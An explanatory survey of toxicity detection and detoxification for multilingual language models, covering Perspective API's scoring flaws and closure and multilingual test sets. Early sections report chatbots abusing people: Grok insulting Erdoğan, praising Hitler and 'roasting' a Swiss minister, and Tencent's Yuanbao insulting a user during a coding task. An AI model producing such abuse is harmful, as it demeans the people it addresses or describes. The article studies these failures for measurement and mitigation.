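# Toxicity detection and detoxification in multilingual language models

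## What toxicity is and what changes across languages

Toxicity, in research on language models, means rude, disrespectful or abusive language. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Since that text contains insults, threats and slurs, the model can produce them too. Researchers build detectors, which recognise toxic text whether a person or a model wrote it, and look for detoxification methods, which make a model less likely to write it. Most of this work began with English. Chatbots now converse in dozens of languages, but the detectors and safeguards work better in some of them than in others.

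In July 2025 a failure of this kind reached a Turkish court. The Associated Press's *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a report by the pro-government channel A Haber that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted vulgarities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother while answering users on the social network X. The users had asked their questions in Turkish, according to media reports cited in Cyprus Mail's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Accounts differ on how much the court blocked. The Associated Press wrote of a ban on access to Grok, Cyprus Mail wrote of a block on some of its content, and the transport minister said that Turkey had not imposed a total ban. The narrower account fits better with a statement by Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert in Istanbul, that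 the authorities had identified some 50 posts.

The Grok case is good evidence that a widely used chatbot can produce abuse in a language other than English, but poor evidence that Turkish was the reason. In the same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made offensive comments about Polish politicians, the latter recorded in Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). xAI blamed the events of 8 July on an update, live for 16 hours, that made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model" in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions a few days earlier so that it would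 not avoid politically incorrect claims. Showing a weakness specific to Turkish would require putting the same questions to the same version of the model in Turkish and in English and comparing the answers.

### Toxicity and its neighbours

The usual working definition comes from Perspective API, a scoring service by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Besides describing the wording, this definition predicts a reader's reaction, which makes toxicity hard to carry from one language to another because readers differ. In Korean, the plain verb endings that friends use with each other can insult an older stranger, though no single word in the sentence is rude. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies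 for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists honorifics of this sort among the features that show how poorly current models separate toxicity from accepted usage.

A vulgar word is profanity however the speaker uses it. Hate speech attacks a person or group because of a protected characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. It is narrower than toxicity, which also includes abuse unrelated to such characteristics. A harmful request asks a model for help with something dangerous or illegal, even if it is worded politely.

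The literature does not consistently distinguish toxicity from harm. Khapre, Mersha and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems*, treat the two as synonyms, and their list of terms used for toxicity ranges from flaming to fake news. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies and found schemes with between one and 44 categories. The names and definitions varied so much that the datasets are difficult to merge. They propose putting offensive language and instructions for crime or weapons under separate headings. That division is more useful because a method that works on one often does nothing for the other.

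National laws can also prohibit speech that isn't toxic. The Turkish statutes in the Grok case punish insults to the president with up to four years in prison. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reports that Turkish courts also blocked posts about alleged favouritism in public hiring and about fake diplomas. Such allegations can be made without rude language, whether or not they are true.

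Four short examples test the definitions. The first is a message between friends: "You jammy bastard, you got the job!" It contains a profanity that is an insult in other settings, but it is not toxic because nobody would leave the conversation over it. A filter based on a list of bad words will flag it anyway.

Suppose a gay man invites "all my fellow queers" to choir practice. "Queer" is a reclaimed slur, a word once used to insult a group and since adopted by its members. His invitation is neither toxic nor hateful, but the same phrase from a hostile stranger could be both. The text alone may not reveal who is speaking, so interpreting the words better cannot fully settle such a case.

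A sentence can be toxic without containing a rude word. "They are charming people, though naturally one would not let them handle money" is disrespectful, and a member of the group it describes would have good reason to leave the conversation. If "they" are an ethnic or religious group, the sentence is also hate speech, at least for anyone who counts a demeaning generalisation as an attack. Khapre and colleagues call an implied insult like this one implicit toxicity. Some datasets label such remarks separately. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), for example, has labels for condescension and unfair generalisation.

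Last, a user politely asks a chatbot for help making a weapon. The request is harmful, but it is not toxic by any definition above, so a toxicity detector would not be expected to flag it.

### Refusing dangerous requests and staying civil

A model can be good at refusing requests for help making weapons and still insult people. At the start of January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot by the Chinese company Tencent, to debug and change some code, and it insulted the user. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) quotes the reply, which was in Chinese. The prompts contained nothing prohibited or sensitive, by the user's account in The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), and the insults came twice within two hours. Tencent called it a rare malfunction unrelated to anything the user did, according to TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant*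 (2026). One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that screening requests is not enough, since these requests contained nothing to catch.

In refusal training, developers further train a model on examples in which dangerous questions are politely declined, and the model learns to associate features of those questions with refusing. A request to fix a web page has none of those features, so the model complies, and the refusal examples have little effect on the tone of its response. Developers usually train for courtesy too, so refusal and tone are not wholly separate in practice. But before either kind of training, the model learned to continue text, including angry text. Researchers call it toxic degeneration when a model continues a prompt with toxic text, even when the prompt is harmless.

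A model can also fail in the reverse way, by explaining a dangerous procedure in calm, polite language. A toxicity classifier, which scores a text between 0 and 1, would score that answer near 0. The usual measure for this failure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Because toxicity scores measure civility and the unsafe-response rate measures refusal, a low value on one does not imply a low value on the other.

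Safety failures and toxicity overlap when a user asks a model for abuse. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok*, a Swiss pensioner asked Grok in March 2026, in vulgar and sexualised terms, to "roast" the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, and shared the result on X. Keller-Sutter filed a complaint. A refusal would have prevented the toxic text. Dan and colleagues build their survey on this overlap and treat "safety failure" and "toxicity elicitation" as two views of the same problem. That is right for a user who sets out to extract insults. However, much of the evidence on weakened safeguards comes from counting answers to dangerous requests of all kinds, from which we can learn little about insults in ordinary conversation.

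### Three tasks

Research on toxic text divides into three tasks, and the datasets that Dan and colleagues catalogue fall into the same three groups. In classification, a system decides whether a text is toxic, or how toxic it is. Success means agreement with human labels, and the system can err by missing abuse or by flagging innocent speech.

Researchers measure how toxic a language model's output is by giving the model the beginnings of texts, letting it continue each one, usually several times, and scoring the continuations. RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, established this format with 100,000 English prompts from the web.

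Text detoxification is the task of rewriting a toxic sentence as a neutral one with the same meaning. For example, "This idiotic update broke everything" might become "This update broke everything". The result must be free of toxicity, keep the content and read naturally. These requirements can conflict, since deleting every word would remove the toxicity but also the content. Text detoxification is easily confused with "detoxification" on its own, which refers to changing a model rather than a sentence.

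Researchers mostly score continuations and rewrites with an automatic classifier, so evaluating generation and detoxification depends on detection. This matters a good deal outside English. If the classifier misses insults in some language, it will rate a model that writes them as non-toxic and count rewrites that leave them in as successful.

### How one model handles many languages

Before a model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is split into several. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them using the surrounding text. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they exist only while the model processes that text. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how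 each layer computes. A chatbot's model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A multilingual encoder such as XLM-R instead outputs the vectors, which a classifier can then use.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts missing or next tokens in an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set, such as comments that people have labelled as toxic or not, or conversations with courteous replies.

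A multilingual model uses one vocabulary of tokens and one set of weights for all its languages. Some tokens appear in several languages, such as "idiot" in English and French. More importantly, the same weights have to predict text in every language, and insults appear in similar contexts across languages, near accusations and angry replies. The model uses its weights efficiently by giving words with similar uses similar vectors, whatever their language. A classifier trained on English labels learns where toxic text lies in this vector space, so it can recognise some toxic text in Spanish without Spanish labels. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and Dan and colleagues attribute it to the shared vocabulary and the multilingual pretraining.

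Transfer is weaker for languages that make up little of the model's training data. Languages are called high-resource if they have plenty of digital text and labelled data, and low-resource if they have little of either. Krasnodębska and colleagues use a six-class scale from Joshi et al. (2020), which runs from the "Winners", with rich data and strong institutional support, to the "Left-Behinds", with virtually no usable digital text. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. Burmese and Tagalog each have tens of millions of speakers, but each appears only once in the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed.

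Even in a high-resource language, models handle some forms poorly. Hindi speakers typing on a phone often use transliteration, which means writing a language in another script. The Hindi word for "fool", बेवकूफ़, becomes bewakoof, bevkoof or bewkuf in Latin letters. Readers recognise these as the same word, but a model processes them as different sequences of tokens, and one spelling may appear thousands of times in its training data while another hardly appears at all. Code-switching, or alternating between two or more languages within a conversation or sentence, as in the Hindi-English mixture called Hinglish, adds to the difficulty. Dialects, which are regional or social varieties with their own words and grammar, are also difficult for detectors because most labelled data follows the standard language. A detector may therefore miss a dialect's insults or mistake its ordinary expressions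 for abuse.

### The taxonomy of Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen

The survey by Dan and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) provides the field's current taxonomy of threats, tasks, detectors and mitigations. It classifies threats by whether a prompt uses one language or several, whether it keeps to the standard script, whether translation is involved, and whether the harm is universal or depends on local norms. The threats range from simply changing the language to fine-tuning that damages a finished model's safeguards.

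Toxicity can be detected with multilingual encoders; with translate-then-classify, which translates the text into English and runs an English classifier on it; with probes that look for toxic features in a model's internal vectors; or with general language models used as judges. Mitigations differ mainly in at what point they intervene.

| Where the method acts | Family | What happens |
|---|---|---|
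| Training data | Data filtering | Developers remove toxic text, or give it less weight, before training |
| Weights | Supervised and preference tuning | Further training on chosen examples, or on pairs of better and worse responses, shifts the model's behaviour |
| Activations, sometimes selected weights | Representation editing | An intervention weakens the internal features that go with toxic text |
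| Next-word choice | Decoding-time steering | A second model or classifier lowers the probability of toxic continuations while the main model's weights stay as they are |
| Output, and often the incoming prompt | Guard models and text detoxification | A separate system blocks the text or rewrites it |

What a method needs in each language depends on where it intervenes. A data filter is only as good as its detector for that language. Steering often relies on auxiliary models trained on examples of toxic and harmless text, and Dan and colleagues regard the shortage of data for such models as a central bottleneck outside the large languages. They recommend combining the families of methods, arguing that each covers failures the others miss. They base this judgement on reading the literature, without a meta-analysis, and warn that the results they compare come from different models, datasets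 and detectors. Of the 43 studies of safety beyond English that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, only 11 proposed any mitigation.

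## How toxicity is scored, and the closure of Perspective API

To test whether any of these methods makes a model less toxic, researchers need to score the toxicity of its output. For most of the past decade, they have usually used Perspective API. The field also took its working definition of toxicity from this Jigsaw service. Google is closing it on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to use it to check old results or score new models on the same scale.

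### What a toxicity score means

Perspective API scores a text between 0 and 1 for toxicity and gives separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Most researchers keep only the toxicity score. Jigsaw trained the models on comments labelled by paid raters. According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation on the site of ModsysML, a moderation toolkit, three to ten raters tagged each comment, and the label was the share who found it toxic, so a comment that six of ten raters found toxic was labelled 0.6.

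A score is therefore a prediction of what share of readers would find a text toxic. In a passage quoted on GitHub, Jigsaw explained that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight out of ten people would perceive it as toxic. Rieder and Skop point out in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021) that the score does not measure how bad the text is. A childish insult that every reader recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them miss.

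That reading is valid only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that an average of eight in ten readers object to texts scoring 0.8. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scores are not calibrated. One reason is that Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, far more than on a normal forum. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. In a half-and-half dataset, 80% of the comments containing it are toxic, but on a forum where one comment in twenty is toxic, only 17% are. The scores may still rank comments roughly correctly, but a user can't take 0.8 as the chance that a given comment is toxic.

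Perspective also scored each text without the conversation around it. Programs could send context with a comment, but the models did not use it. Someone who writes "He told me to go back where I came from" is reporting an insult, but most of the words come from the insult itself. Researchers at Oxford and other institutions tested Perspective on texts that quote or mention hate speech to denounce it. It classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of them correctly, VentureBeat reported in 2021. Hartmann and colleagues add that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This hardly matters for a continuation of one or two sentences, but an insult after that point in a chatbot's longer reply would not affect the score.

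Most uses require a yes-or-no answer, so the user picks a threshold and counts every text that scores above it as toxic. A comment that scores 0.6 counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Tests of language models usually use 0.5. Jigsaw recommended trying 0.7 or 0.9 for studies of harassment and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering training data, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. There is no natural cutoff, because the right threshold depends on whether missed abuse or false alarms do more damage. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often did not report which threshold they used.

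### From single scores to a rating of a model

In tests in the RealToxicityPrompts format, a model usually writes 25 continuations of each prompt. Researchers summarise the continuations' toxicity scores with three measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above the threshold. Average toxicity is the mean score of all continuations.

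Suppose a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations of the first prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and those of the second score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Now suppose the model writes equivalent text in another language, and the scorer gives each continuation 60% of its original score.

| Measure | Original scores | Same text, scored at 0.6 of those values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | (0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.50 | (0.42 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.30 |
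| Toxicity probability, threshold 0.5 | 1 of 2 prompts = 50% | 0 of 2 prompts = 0% |
| Average toxicity | 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25 | 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15 |

The model looks safer in the second language on every measure, although the model itself hasn't changed. Toxicity probability falls the most because the only score above the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.42. A researcher who knew about the bias could lower the threshold to 0.3 for that language and get a toxicity probability of 50% again. But finding the factor of 0.6 requires human labels in both languages, and the correction works only if the factor is about the same for all texts.

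The three measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested mGPT, a small multilingual model, on toxic prompts in 17 languages before trying to detoxify it. Its average toxicity was 0.121, so the typical continuation was civil. Yet 46.8% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and the expected maximum toxicity was 0.502. These last two measures describe the worst of many continuations, which matters more than the typical one for a chatbot with millions of users.

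Measures of the worst case also depend on the number of attempts. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, about 40% of prompts will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, but only 10% will in five. HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranks language models, uses five. Partly for this reason, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* against comparing HELM's figures with those of studies that follow the usual protocol.

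### Equivalent text, unequal scores

The factor of 0.6 was invented, but Perspective's scores do differ between languages. Nogara et al. (2023) used it to score multilingual Twitter conversations and random Wikipedia summaries, and German text consistently scored higher than text in any other language. Germans on Twitter might really be ruder than other users, but encyclopaedia entries are neutral in every language, so the higher scores for German Wikipedia summaries suggest a fault in the scorer.

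Perspective made the opposite error in Hindi. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, a comparison that Hartmann and colleagues take from Ghosh and colleagues (2021). We can't infer from one word how Hindi scores differ on average, but the gap can be far wider than in the worked example, and wide enough for a model to use a strong insult and still pass any commonly used threshold.

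Toxicity scores can also be too low for some words and too high for others within one country. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, reports that Perspective gave low scores to terms that Indians consider toxic, such as "presstitute", a blend of "press" and "prostitute" used against journalists. But the words "muslim" and "hindu" raised the scores of harmless sentences. No single correction factor can fix this, because some scores need to be raised and others lowered.

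The training data may be part of the explanation. Jigsaw machine-translated labelled English comments for languages with few forum comments. The translated comments include English insults but none of the insults that only speakers of the target language use. A model trained on them could do well on a translated test set and still miss those insults.

Perspective API does not score text in most of the world's languages. It supports 18, counting Hinglish as a separate language, but not Bengali, Swahili or Turkish. According to Google's technical specification, a program that submits text in an unsupported language gets an error message. Perspective therefore could not be used to judge Grok's Turkish posts. Its coverage has also affected which languages researchers study. Li and colleagues chose their 17 languages because Perspective covers them, so their results, like those of other studies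 that depend on the service, leave out the languages with the least data.

### How a comment filter became a research standard

Perspective was originally a tool for discussions between people. Jigsaw started in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. Its Conversation AI group met women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world, and concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations. The phrase "leave a discussion" in the definition of toxicity comes from that conclusion. Rieder and Skop describe how the group collected comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid crowd workers to label them. The New York Times contributed 16 million comments that its moderators had accepted or rejected since 2007.

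Perspective API launched in 2017 and was free. Jigsaw (2021) announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion a day from more than 1,000 partners. The New York Times used it and tripled the number of articles open to comments. In these settings a moderator could correct the score, and Conversation AI advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

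Developers of language models also came to use Perspective, both to evaluate their models and to remove toxic text from training data. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it for evaluation. People rarely checked the individual scores, since the point was to process more text than they could read. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the service spread partly because others already used it. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM had adopted Perspective, a researcher who chose a different scorer had nothing to compare the results with.

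Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it alongside other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 critiqued it. In the 140 papers that used it to measure or filter text, errors in its scores could affect the findings or the models trained on the filtered data.

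### A definition that the labels do not match

Perspective's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The raters' instructions, quoted by Rieder and Skop, required only one of the two, since a comment could be rude "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The "jammy bastard" message between friends is not toxic by the public definition, but a rater who sees it without context can reasonably mark it as rude. Because the model learned from the raters' labels, researchers who cited the public definition were describing something narrower than what they measured.

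The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some users, then, read on because of the toxic posts. A post can be rude without driving people away, so a scorer that merges the two properties can't measure either one cleanly.

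Researchers also used the toxicity score to measure things it was never meant for, such as hate speech and political incivility. Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility, and the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that the tool flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. A politician can be uncivil in polite words, so the low F1 reflects the choice of a toxicity score to measure incivility as much as the quality of the score itself.

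### Scores that changed over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not choose a version and were not always told about changes. Retraining did correct some false positives. The prompt "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" had a toxicity score of 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 by February 2023. Scores for several prompts about the "IoT" (internet of things) also improved.

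Pozzobon and colleagues found these cases by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the field's best-known test set, with Perspective API, which had produced the original labels. Around 10,000 prompts that were scored as toxic in 2020 no longer were, while 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net drop of 49%, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the counts in the Pozzobon paper's table fall from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a drop of 46%.

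They then rescored the saved outputs of the 37 models in HELM. The benchmark's main measure, the toxic fraction, is the share of all continuations that are toxic. It changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed. Most of the changes in value were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top, but the old ranking could easily have misled a reader choosing between two models in the middle.

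The problem is worse for research on detoxification. Newer versions of Perspective mostly gave lower scores, so anyone who tested a new method in 2023 and copied the results of older methods from a 2021 paper gave the new method an unfair advantage. UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months before the rescoring, had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332. Rescoring the same texts gave 0.236, a drop large enough to be mistaken for a real improvement. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring every text on the same date, which requires researchers to publish their models' outputs and, from January 2027, to use a scorer other than Perspective.

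### One tool as filter, labeller and examiner

Developers used Perspective to remove toxic text before training a model. Researchers used its scores as labels for training other classifiers and for steering methods, then used it again to grade the results. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular. For example, if the scorer underrates the toxicity of a Hindi insult, the filter leaves the insult in the training data, and a classifier trained on the scorer's labels learns to classify it as harmless. The finished model then produces the insult, and the scorer gives that output a low toxicity score.

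Using the same scorer to filter training data and test the model also hides the opposite error. If the scorer overrates the toxicity of the word "gay", the filter discards ordinary writing by and about gay people. Vasserman described this danger to Tech Brew and said that Jigsaw had added harmless sentences containing such words to its own training data. Hartmann and colleagues list dialect and reclaimed slurs among the other language that is overrated. A model that has seen little of this language will rarely produce it, so it will appear to have improved when tested with the same scorer.

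The argument is logically sound, since checking a tool against its own scores can't reveal its errors. Hartmann and colleagues show from published papers that researchers used Perspective at each stage, and they name DExperts, a 2021 steering method, as a case where Perspective both supplied the labels and graded the outcome. They did not measure how far errors grew from one stage to the next, so it is less clear how much damage this circularity did. People can provide an independent check by labeling a sample of the final outputs by hand, provided that they speak the language and have not seen the scores.

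### The closure and the archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for the closure: advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service, and it stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and published the scores of 5.9 million texts. The archive contains record numbers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must fetch from the original datasets. Anyone who builds a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive can't score a new model's output, and it reflects Perspective only as it was in mid-2026. Nearly a third of its records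 come from a single English dataset, CivilComments. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and they have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and rater guidelines.

They also qualify their criticism by noting that Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and bias tests, so outsiders could find faults that would have stayed hidden in a closed product. For example, we know about the mismatch with the definition because the rater instructions were public. A rival with fewer known faults may simply have had fewer people looking for them. Perspective also beat academic hate-speech models on real-world data in a study by Tonneau and colleagues (2025), though it did poorly in absolute terms. Neither point resolves the problems with comparing old scores or with the Hindi insult.

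### What could replace it

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective API. Five are technical. Every release should have a citable version, and its developers should state what it measures and where that measure no longer applies. The tool should take account of who is speaking to whom, and its scores should reflect how much people agree. Developers should also report performance separately for each language. The other five requirements concern governance. The successor should be independent of any company and of the systems it evaluates, and its weights and training data should be open. Its developers should define toxicity together with the communities that abuse affects, submit to regular outside audits and get their funding from several institutions.

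Reporting performance by language would have exposed many of Perspective's failures, but it would not be enough for comparing languages. A classifier could rank comments perfectly within both Hindi and English while giving Hindi comments 0.6 times the score of equally toxic English ones. The results for each language would look excellent, but a comparison of scores between them would be wrong. Detecting this error requires equivalent texts in both languages, labeled by native speakers.

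Some of the requirements are hard to reconcile with privacy, because information about speakers, targets and raters helps explain a score but is also personal data about people who may already be at risk. Funding is the other obstacle, because research grants end long before a scorer stops needing maintenance. Dynabench, a testing platform that began at Meta, moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022, which offers a precedent for handing over such a tool.

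No existing replacement meets all of these requirements. Detoxify, an open classifier, is closest to Perspective in design. Anyone can download it and keep using the same version, which solves the problem of silent retraining. But its developers trained it on Jigsaw's public data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers only seven languages. They also warn that it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name, so users risk the same silent retraining they had with Perspective.

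Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of what to flag, as does CoPE, an open model with nine billion parameters. Willner (2026), who co-founded the company that offers CoPE, reports in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that it labels text by any written policy as accurately as GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model. A written policy can fit a community's norms better than a fixed score, but research groups with different policies are measuring different things. To compare their results, they would have to publish their policies and the model version.

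Many users are turning to general language models instead. Staff at Discourse, a company that makes forum software, recommend this to customers. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites several studies in which proprietary models detected harmful content more accurately than earlier commercial tools. Language models also have weaknesses as judges, and a company can quietly update a proprietary model, as Jigsaw did with Perspective.

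Hartmann and colleagues advise that new evaluations use human labels where possible and report scores from calibrated open classifiers alongside them. Researchers can calibrate these classifiers with existing labelled data in Spanish or German, but Burmese has hardly any, so they would first have to pay native speakers to label a sample of the model's output.

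## Test sets: which languages they cover and why results do not compare

A scorer rates the text a model writes, which depends on the prompt, so researchers need Hausa prompts to test a model in Hausa. They can translate English prompts by machine, pay people to adapt them, collect text that Hausa speakers have already written, or have another model generate new prompts. Each source introduces its own errors, which affect the scores.

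### Four ways to get prompts in a new language

Machine translation is the cheapest way to build a multilingual test set. To test Aya, an open multilingual model, its developers machine-translated 10,000 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and used the first half of each as a prompt. They removed prompts that scored as toxic, to measure how often harmless prompts lead to toxic text. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that every model in the test was much more likely to write toxic text in German and Portuguese than in the other languages. The developers warned that Perspective API, which they used to score toxicity, might be the cause.

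Perspective rates some translations higher than their originals. *From One to Many* (2024) machine-translated 50 hateful English sentences and scored every version. In Portuguese, 34 of the 50 scored higher than in English, although the researchers had checked those translations and found them correct. In an earlier study they cite, scores fell when text was translated from Portuguese to English. If machine translation made text harsher, those scores should have risen, so the scorer is the more likely cause of the difference.

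This bias can also change which prompts are in the test. Suppose a harmless sentence scores 0.45 in English and 0.55 in German. A filter that removes prompts scoring above 0.5 keeps the English version and drops the German one, so the two languages are no longer tested on the same prompts.

Some translations are also bad. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) describes UbuntuGuard, a test set whose developers put Hausa and Swahili through the same steps. On the developers' own quality measure, which had a pass mark of 70, policy documents scored 93 in Swahili and 66 in Hausa, but the developers released the Hausa documents anyway. Hausa conversations also scored 93, so the translation system could handle the language but not formal documents in it.

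Transcreation adapts a text to another language so that its effect carries over, not only its wording. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of replacing George Washington with Toussaint Louverture, the Haitian revolutionary leader, in Haitian French. The result reads naturally, but the substitution depends on one person's view of what is equivalent. An insult to Louverture may offend Haitians more than an insult to Washington offends Americans.

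Prompts taken from text that people wrote in their own language include the local insults that translations lack, but they differ between languages in subject as well as wording. Toxic passages are also rare, so researchers find them with a classifier. If the classifier misses an insult, the text containing it is either labeled harmless or left out of the test.

Models can generate prompts in any quantity. ToxiGen, for instance, contains 274,000 machine-written English statements about protected groups, some toxic and some benign. But Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* that data selected by models tends to contain too little veiled toxicity. A model that writes poor Hausa also can't generate good Hausa prompts. UbuntuGuard's developers generated material from English questions and then translated it, which combines the errors of generation and translation.

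### How researchers built the main test sets

The sentences in RealToxicityPrompts come from web pages that Reddit users had linked to (*aiXamine*, 2025). Gehman and colleagues split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Most of the prompts are harmless, but in the 2020 tests, models produced toxic text from these too. Larger models were not necessarily more toxic.

Jain and colleagues wanted naturally occurring prompts in more languages. They took over 100 million documents from two web-text collections, mC4 and The Pile, and scored them with Perspective. For each of 17 languages, they picked 6,250 documents from each quarter of the toxicity scale, for 25,000 per language and 425,000 in all. They used the first half of each document as a prompt. These prompts average about 400 tokens, far longer than the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts.

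The toxic quarters were hard to fill because mC4 excludes pages containing words from a list of obscenities. In nine languages, fewer than one document in 10,000 was toxic, so Jain and colleagues machine-translated about 70,000 toxic texts into those languages. The translations make up a sixth of the whole set but almost a third of the prompts in those nine languages, and they are concentrated among the toxic prompts.

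They defend this by citing a correlation of 0.725 between the toxicity scores of originals and translations. This is weaker support than it seems, because at that level the original's score accounts for only about half of the variation in the translation's score. The correlation also would not reveal a uniform bias, such as every German score being 0.1 too high.

RTP-LX starts from 1,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Half are openly toxic, and half are milder but led to a toxic continuation in the original text. One professional translator per language adapted them. Nobody knows how many sentences the translators changed. They thought many American references, such as Donald Trump, needed no replacement, so the set still tests languages such as Finnish and Thai largely on American subjects.

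To correct for this, de Wynter and colleagues added 50 to 100 culture-specific prompts for each language except English. The prompts had to contain no profanity, be hard to translate into English, and be able to elicit text that offends native speakers. In Thai, even a neutral question about the role of a monarch can qualify, because criticism of the royal family offends many people and is legally risky. Three annotators per language labelled the prompts, and the team used the labelled set to test language models as judges of toxicity. A list of toxic words flagged only 24% of the toxic prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, so a model can't do well on this set just by spotting toxic words.

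### What models scored in 2024, and since

Jain and colleagues tested 62 models and concluded that toxicity is higher in languages with fewer resources and in larger models. Both findings are now dated and weaker than they sound.

| Model (2024 or earlier) | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
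| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion parameters | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

These are average toxicity scores. The increases for GPT-3.5-Turbo are small, and BLOOMZ does best in the middle group. "Low-resource" here means class 3 on Joshi et al.'s scale from 0 to 5. Indonesian is the only one of the 17 languages in that class in de Wynter and colleagues' list, so the last column probably covers only Indonesian. Jain and colleagues say that their set doesn't extend to truly low-resource languages because no detector existed for them.

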